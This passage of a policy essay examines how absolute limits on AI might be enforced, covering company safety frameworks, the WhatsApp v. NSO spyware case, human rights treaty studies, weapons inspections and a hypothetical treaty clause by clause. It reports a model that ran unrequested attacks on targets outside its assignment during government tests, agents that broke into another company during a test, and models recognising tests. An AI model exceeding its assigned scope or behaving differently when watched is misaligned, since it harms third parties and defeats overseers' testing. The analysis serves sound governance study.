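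The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross also set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A UN group of experts has discussed these weapons since 2016, but it works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but limited both to non-military matters. As Viveros Álvarez notes, the EU's AI Act also excludes military AI. The new institutions therefore provide the least coverage of the uses of AI by which states could kill the most people.

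### Limits that companies set for themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, classifies dangerous capabilities by level, and the highest level is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a critical standard.

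The company had to apply this rule in 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It also suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These pauses came after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the Critical level, and it began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the full capability.

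OpenAI may have done what its framework requires, since the halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard, decided when the model met it, and had a commercial interest in that decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. The Institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. The result is useful evidence about the model, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke its rule, and the Institute has no power to enforce that rule.

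The law can give such promises some force. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, the largest AI developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic, another leading AI developer, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer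 pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for this change is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to less careful rivals that build the same system anyway. But peremptory norms rest on the opposite reasoning. A state may not commit torture even if its enemy does, and the prohibition would protect nobody if it lapsed whenever a rival violated it. A pause that depends on competitors' progress may be good policy, but it is not an absolute limit. Anthropic could also rewrite its policy by itself, which no state can do with a peremptory norm.

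Anthropic did keep two other limits under pressure. Its $200 million contract with the US defence department barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the company refused to drop these terms, according to the Global Call's organisers, and the department labelled it a "supply chain risk". A supplier can enforce a limit against a government without a court or a claimant by refusing to sell. This works only while the company can afford the loss and the government cannot buy a similar system elsewhere.

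On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These are ways of supervising a company, but an auditor also needs a rule for judging what it finds. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An honest auditor could still detect a danger the company had missed, and publicity might make the company act.

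### Systems that states run or buy

State immunity matters when a foreign government runs an AI system. It does not protect OpenAI or Anthropic when they act as ordinary businesses. If a government uses AI to find dissidents at home and then arrests them, the surveillance and arrests are sovereign acts, and courts in other countries will normally have to dismiss a claim. If it spies from abroad on someone in London, that person might defeat its immunity defence in a British court, as the activists did in *Bahrain v. Shehabi*. The outcome would depend on where the system acted, regardless of whether it used AI.

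Governments often buy such tools from private companies, which may claim that the state's immunity protects them too. The leading case concerns Pegasus, spyware that takes over phones. A government could buy AI for surveillance in the same way, though Pegasus is not itself an AI system. In 2019 WhatsApp sued the Israeli company NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, in California for using WhatsApp's servers to send the spyware to about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it sold only to governments and acted as their agent, so it should have the same immunity as a foreign official acting for his state.

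In November 2021 the federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected that defence. A 1976 US statute defines which organisations count as part of a foreign state, and NSO did not claim to fit the definition. The judges held that organisations can get immunity only under the statute, so a private company outside the definition cannot claim it under older, judge-made law. In January 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal.

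NSO had a serious argument for immunity. In *Jones*, the House of Lords refused to let claimants sue Saudi officials because this would have got around the state's immunity, and the same objection could apply to suing a state's contractor. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), another US appeals court had treated a private security firm as immune because it was following Saudi orders. But a company that sells the same product to many governments for profit is less plausibly an arm of any one of them. If every contractor shared its customer's immunity, a state could extend it to any business it hired.

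The California ruling leaves two ways AI developers or their staff might still claim immunity. The 1976 statute covers a company if a foreign state directly owns most of its shares and the company was not set up in the United States or a third country. A government that bought control of its national AI developer could therefore give it an immunity that NSO lacked, although ordinary sales of the system would probably fall under the commercial exception. The ruling also concerns only organisations, so an individual engineer could argue that he worked on a foreign government's behalf and that judge-made immunity for officials should protect him.

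#### What WhatsApp won

The case then continued for years. NSO argued that much of the evidence, including the code for Pegasus, was a state secret that it could not lawfully produce in the United States. WhatsApp's law firm, Davis Polk, recalls that it had to win that dispute to obtain the evidence. A company without immunity can therefore still use its ties to a state to delay a case, and an AI contractor could make a similar claim about its models.

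In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable for violating US and California computer hacking laws and breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. This reduced the total award to $4,447,190.

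The judge also permanently forbade NSO to target WhatsApp and its users, which was worse for NSO than the damages. NSO warned in court filings that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. In December 2025 the judge refused to suspend the order during an appeal, partly because NSO had not shown that it was likely to win (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025)).

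NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the damages and the ban (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). In May 2026 the CPJ, which defends journalists, and ten other groups asked the appeals court to keep the ban (CPJ, 2026). NSO filed a further brief in August, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

WhatsApp, the claimant with the right to sue, was a wealthy company whose servers NSO had misused. Its damages did not compensate the people whose phones NSO had targeted, and the governments that chose the targets were not defendants. When journalists from El Salvador brought their own claim against NSO in California, the trial court dismissed it because the court thought California was not a convenient place to hear the case. The journalists appealed. *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses*, by the American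 privacy organisation EPIC, argues that the WhatsApp case has since undermined the court's reason, because NSO's witnesses travelled to California and testified.

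## Whether an absolute AI limit needs its own enforcement machinery

WhatsApp could sue NSO because it had the money for years of litigation and NSO had no immunity. An absolute AI limit would also have to bind governments, which are much harder to sue, so some supporters of such a limit want it to include enforcement from the start. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for this in general terms. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed a specific body, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, to enforce global red lines. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

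The argument for machinery of this kind, meaning courts, inspectors, complaint procedures and funds, has three premises:

1. A prohibition holds better if somebody can detect breaches, rule on them and attach consequences to them.
2. Absolute AI limits resemble peremptory norms in the way that matters here, which is that those most able to break them also control most of the means of enforcing them.
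3. Governments can add machinery to an AI limit without losing the states it needs or weakening the limit itself.

### Treaties and torture ratings

Before co-writing *Outcasting*, Hathaway carried out the best-known test of whether human rights treaties change behaviour. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture and genocide.

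Hathaway's simplest comparison slightly favours the treaties. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture), parties to the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and other states 2.76. States that had also accepted Article 21 of the Convention, which lets other parties complain about them, averaged 2.06, against 2.85 for states that had not. But governments that seldom torture may be more willing to accept complaints, so Hathaway adjusted for factors including each state's wealth, wars, level of democracy and record in the previous year. After this adjustment, the advantage of the states that had accepted Article 21 disappeared. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several were associated with worse ones.

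Hathaway suggests that governments get credit for joining a treaty while few outsiders check what they do afterwards, so joining can replace reform. She recommends independent experts with the power to investigate, and raises the possibility of a probationary period before a state becomes a full member.

This explanation favours enforcement machinery, but her results support it less than one might expect. The European Convention on Human Rights has a court that individuals can use, yet states that had joined it had trials that were less fair than her model predicted. She answers that European states are under strong pressure from their neighbours to join, even if they cannot or will not comply, and that the toughest procedures in regional treaties were used relatively little. She may be right, but her call for better monitoring then rests more on her theory than on her figures.

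Most of the bad results lost statistical significance when Hathaway recorded only whether a state had ratified a treaty, not how long ago. She also could not rule out that worse governments were more inclined to ratify.

Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, disputes the ratings themselves. He argues that organisations that report on human rights have become stricter. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, they look harder for abuse, search in more places and count more acts as abuse. A police force that behaved the same way in 1980 and 2000 would therefore get a worse rating in 2000, when its government was also more likely to have ratified the Convention. Once Fariss corrected for this, ratification was associated with greater respect for human rights. Treaties may have improved governments' conduct, or governments that already respected rights more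 may have been more likely to join, or both.

The correction undermines the claim that treaties make things worse. The number of breaches an AI inspectorate reports could be a similarly misleading measure of its performance, since competent inspectors will find more of them.

Neither study gives much reason to expect that a prohibition would restrain the governments that most need restraining. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Justice Lost* (2007) examined the most repressive states and concluded that human rights treaties had not mattered there.

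### Prosecutions and police stations

Trials test enforcement more directly because they hold individuals responsible for their actions. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Kim and Sikkink, 2010) covers 100 countries that had become democracies, emerged from civil war or gained independence. It compares repression between 1980 and 2004 in those that had prosecuted officials for human rights violations and those that had not. Prosecutions were associated with later declines in repression. David Scheffer, reviewing Sikkink's book *The Justice Cascade*, reports that trials in neighbouring countries also seemed to reduce repression, and that trials during civil wars did not make matters worse.

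A follow-up study, *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (Kim and Sikkink 2012), found the association even where a prosecution ended without a conviction, and found it particularly strong for torture. So the risk of a public trial may deter officials even if they expect to escape prison.

The study's main weakness is that countries choose whether to prosecute. A government strong enough to put generals on trial may already have its police under control, and statistical adjustments can only partly separate the effect of the trials from the effect of that control. All the countries in the sample had been through a political transition. The study is therefore weak evidence that the prospect of a trial restrains a government that is firmly in power and controls the prosecutors.

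In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley worked with researchers in sixteen countries, including Chile, Georgia, India, Norway and Turkey, to score the extent of torture over the thirty years from 1984. They compared these scores with more than sixty measures meant to prevent torture, which they divided into four groups.

Police conduct in the first hours and days of detention had the largest effect on torture. Torture fell where police used no secret cells, told the family, and let the prisoner see a lawyer and an independent doctor. Good laws made little difference where police did not follow them. Prosecuting torturers had the second-largest effect. Visits by independent monitors had a smaller effect, and complaints bodies had no measurable effect.

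The study covers only sixteen countries, its scores depended on the researchers' judgement, and several of the countries changed their whole political system during the period. But it distinguishes between kinds of enforcement machinery that the other two studies group together. It suggests that the most useful safeguards work inside the police station, before anyone commits a crime against a detainee. A lawyer at the prison on the first evening would have helped Ana more than a right to complain three weeks later.

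### Two weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. A party that suspects another of making biological weapons can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Russia made such a complaint in 2022 about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, while Britain, France and the United States voted against and the other ten members abstained.

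The Soviet Union helped bring about the biological weapons treaty, then broke it by building a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role only in 1992. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest laboratories and companies.

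Under the chemical treaty, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects factories and has verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept or rebuilt enough to kill more than eighty people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the treaty's parties voted to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, about five months after Russia declared its stockpile destroyed.

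Inspectors made these breaches much harder to deny, though they did not prevent them. They also oversaw the destruction of weapons that would otherwise still exist. It is less clear how much of the difference between the treaties is due to inspection. Chemical weapons take up warehouses, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria and destroy the evidence in a day. The biological treaty may lack inspectors partly because inspection would work less well for biological weapons.

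Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are about as hard to hide as a chemical factory. But the finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and running it takes far less equipment than training it.

### Stigma and obedience

A defender of prohibitions without enforcement machinery can reply that most people who obey a norm never think about inspectors. Chesterman notes that no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (2007) argues that American leaders held back in Korea and Vietnam partly because using such weapons had become shameful. Neither enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union might have. Armies also teach recruits not to shoot prisoners, and most soldiers obey because they think shooting prisoners is wrong or because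 they have been ordered not to.

Stigma and punishment can work together. *Ratification and Human Rights Prosecutions* (Dancy and Sikkink, 2012) attributes the improvement after trials to deterrence combined with "normative communication", meaning that people learn from a trial what their society will not accept. Shame also depends on information, and the Soviet programme attracted little of it while outsiders did not know how large the programme was.

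For AI, the closest historical case is a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed to defer the most dangerous experiments in genetic engineering. They kept to the agreement without inspectors. But Chesterman points out that nearly all of them worked for public institutions and that one meeting could bring together most of the field's leading researchers. AI developers are scattered across rival companies and countries, and a researcher who refuses a task may see a competitor do it. Stigma could still help enforce a limit inside a laboratory if engineers refused to work on a banned project or reported it. Those who spoke out would need protection, and providing it would require some modest enforcement machinery.

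The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the first premise. Inspection and the prospect of personal punishment appear to help, especially when they affect what people do before the harm. These studies do not show that a right to sue afterwards prevents much harm.

### Companies, catastrophes and hidden breaches

The second premise has an obvious difficulty, because companies build most advanced AI systems. Companies have no immunity of their own, and governments can seize their offices, bank accounts and chips. A country with large AI developers could enforce an absolute limit against them through its ordinary regulators and courts, without a new international body.

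The limit again resembles a peremptory norm when that country does not want to enforce it. Its government may be the developer's customer, or may fear that a rival country will get ahead. International law then gives other states little recourse. Chesterman explains that a state is responsible for its own agencies and their contractors, but not directly for what private companies do. It must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not harm other states, so it would not be responsible for an accident that happened despite that care. To make any claim possible at all, he suggests a further red line requiring every AI system to be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state.

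Another difference is that the harm from breaching an AI limit may be beyond compensation, which strengthens the case for enforcement machinery but changes the kind needed. Compensation can pay for Ana's medical care, and it belatedly helped some of the people whom Germany had forced to work. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control in the way the signatories of the Global Call fear, there might be no court left to award damages and no sum that would repair the harm. The threat of a lawsuit could then help only by changing someone's behaviour beforehand.

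Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, makes a related complaint about military AI. The law of armed conflict deals mainly with what happens once a war has begun, but engineers make many of the decisive choices years earlier, when they design a targeting system or its screens. He wants lawyers to examine these preparations in peacetime, through a new treaty in some areas and a broader reading of existing rules in others. At the design stage, investigators can still trace a decision to the person who made it.

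Detection may be the hardest problem. A torture victim knows that she was tortured, but a company that secretly trains a forbidden model may leave no victim, and outsiders may learn of the breach only when somebody uses the model.

#### What outsiders could check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how states could verify an agreement on AI without trusting each other. They considered rules for projects that use thousands of high-end chips, such as requiring developers to assess a powerful model's dangers before deploying it widely. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that if one fails, another may still detect a breach. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that nobody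 has yet built or properly tested many of the devices, and that a monitoring system could itself be abused.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They drafted a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing power used in training. Coalition inspectors would track chips and check how owners use them. The treaty would also ban research that makes dangerous systems possible with less computing power. They believed it could work with 2025 technology, but acknowledged that progress in AI might undermine it and that the political will did not exist.

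That ban on research addresses a weakness in counting chips, which is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that needed 10,000 chips in one year would need about 1,250 two years later, and perhaps fewer than 200 after four. A limit on training size therefore has to fall over time, and inspectors have to watch more and more sites. Chip monitoring can slow the spread of a capability and reveal the largest projects, but it cannot establish that nobody has the capability.

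### Strict terms and willing parties

Enforcement machinery is useless if the states that matter refuse to join. Chesterman calls the weakness of international law "a feature, not a bug", because stricter laws would have fewer adherents. Hathaway similarly warns that governments might respond to the tighter monitoring she proposes by leaving human rights treaties.

The two weapons treaties do not fit this pattern. The chemical treaty is far more intrusive than the biological one, yet it has slightly more parties, at 193. One reason is that, like the Montreal Protocol, it restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. A treaty without inspectors can also lose members. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the ban on anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia. Although no state can withdraw from a peremptory norm, states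 could leave a treaty limiting AI in the same way unless it excluded the usual right to withdraw.

The IAEA shows another way to attract parties. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection in return for help with nuclear energy and medicine, while the nuclear powers kept their military advantage for an unspecified time. An AI agency could offer access to chips or to tested models. This bargain would be harder to reach, because the same chips and often the same models serve both peaceful and dangerous purposes, and because the states with the most advanced AI would themselves have to accept inspectors. But an AI treaty could achieve a lot with few members. If two or three countries host nearly all of the largest training projects, their participation matters more than that of the next hundred countries.

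The premise also includes the uncertain claim that enforcement machinery need not weaken the limit. Inspectors need something they can measure, so negotiators who begin with "no uncontrollable AI" may end with a cap on computing power, which is easier to check but forbids some harmless systems and permits some dangerous ones. Governments also ask for exemptions in return for accepting inspection. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, and a prohibition negotiated on that basis may be absolute but very narrow.

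### Drafting one ban

One of the organisers' examples is a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Suppose that Countries A and B and many others adopt this text:

> No party may release or use an AI system that can disable power grids, water supplies or hospitals without a person approving each target, or allow anyone on its territory to do so.

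A year later, such a system from Country B attacks a hospital in Country A during Ana's surgery and leaves her with a lasting injury. Country B denies that it broke the treaty. Country A can protest or impose sanctions, but no court has jurisdiction, and nobody outside Country B had examined the system before the attack.

**Advance consent to a court.** The drafters first add a clause that lets any party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, and forbid reservations to it. This provides the consent that was missing in the cases against Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates, which ended for lack of it. Country A can now sue, but if a private company released the system, Country B may answer that it supervised its companies with reasonable care. The 1972 convention on liability for space objects, which Chesterman mentions, avoids this defence by making a state "absolutely liable"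 for damage on the ground from an object launched from its territory. With a similar rule, Country A would have to prove only where the system came from and what it did.

The clause allows the court to make an authoritative declaration. It would not have protected the hospital, and a judgment could take as long as the seven years The Gambia waited. States that have refused the court's jurisdiction over genocide, including China, India and the United States, would probably also object to it here.

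**Waiver of immunity.** If Country B's intelligence service ran the system, Ana might want to sue Country B in her own country's courts rather than wait for her government to act. After *Bahrain v. Shehabi*, a British court might already allow this, but most countries have no such ruling. The drafters therefore add a clause in which each party waives its immunity in the courts of any country where a breach causes injury. They have to include a separate waiver of immunity from execution, or Ana could win and still be unable to seize any of Country B's property.

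The waiver adds nothing if the defendant is a company. Even against a state, the claimant would still struggle to prove the case, because an intelligence service will not hand over its code. The waiver might also keep the most important states out of the treaty, since governments with large cyber forces would be exposing their own operations to foreign judges. Even the modest 2004 Convention on state immunity is not yet in force.

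**Inspection before deployment.** The next clause requires developers to notify an international agency before they release a system with advanced hacking abilities. The agency's staff test the system on simulated networks with its safeguards switched off, much as Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra. Unlike the Institute, they can also block the release. This is the first addition that could have kept Ana's operation safe, and it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards.

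An inspection "before deployment" may still come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so an inspection just before public release would have missed that danger. The clause should apply as soon as a developer connects such a system to outside networks or begins a training project above a certain size. Test results can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported in 2025 that some models did recognise tests in their written reasoning, which would make a clean result weaker evidence of how a model behaves in use. A government that hides a military project will not notify anyone, so the agency would also need the power to track chips and visit undeclared sites. The chemical treaty allows surprise inspections at a party's request, but no party appears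 ever to have asked for one.

**A right to complain.** So far, Ana depends on her government to take Country B to the international court. The drafters therefore let anyone harmed by a breach, and any employee who learns of one at work, complain to the agency. The agency must investigate and publish its findings. States have accepted comparable procedures before. Hathaway counted well over 100 parties to the protocol that lets individuals complain to a UN committee about violations of their civil and political rights.

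Given Carver and Handley's results, victims' complaints probably won't prevent much. Reports from employees are more promising, because an engineer may know about a forbidden system months before it does damage. She needs legal protection against dismissal and prosecution, including in Country B, where secrecy laws may make her report a crime.

Finally, every developer covered by the treaty pays into a fund before it releases a system, and Country B guarantees its own developers' payments. Oil importers already finance international funds that compensate people for tanker spills. If the agency or a court finds a breach, the fund pays Ana, so she no longer has to look for property to seize. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had no such fund.

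A fund can make a prohibition look like a charge for doing what it forbids. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. A company that has paid its contribution might likewise think it has bought the right to take the risk. The treaty should therefore state that payment never makes a release lawful, and the agency should be able to shut the system down as well as compensate its victims. No fund could cover the worst cases described in the Global Call.

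The five additions could be split between a treaty and an optional protocol. The treaty, which every party must accept, could contain the prohibition, inspection and protection for employees, because these do the most to prevent harm. It could also include consent to the court if the leading AI states would agree. The waiver of immunity would be safer in an optional protocol; states put the right to complain about civil and political rights in one too. If Country B stayed out of the protocol, Ana would have a weaker claim against it, but inspectors could still examine its systems.
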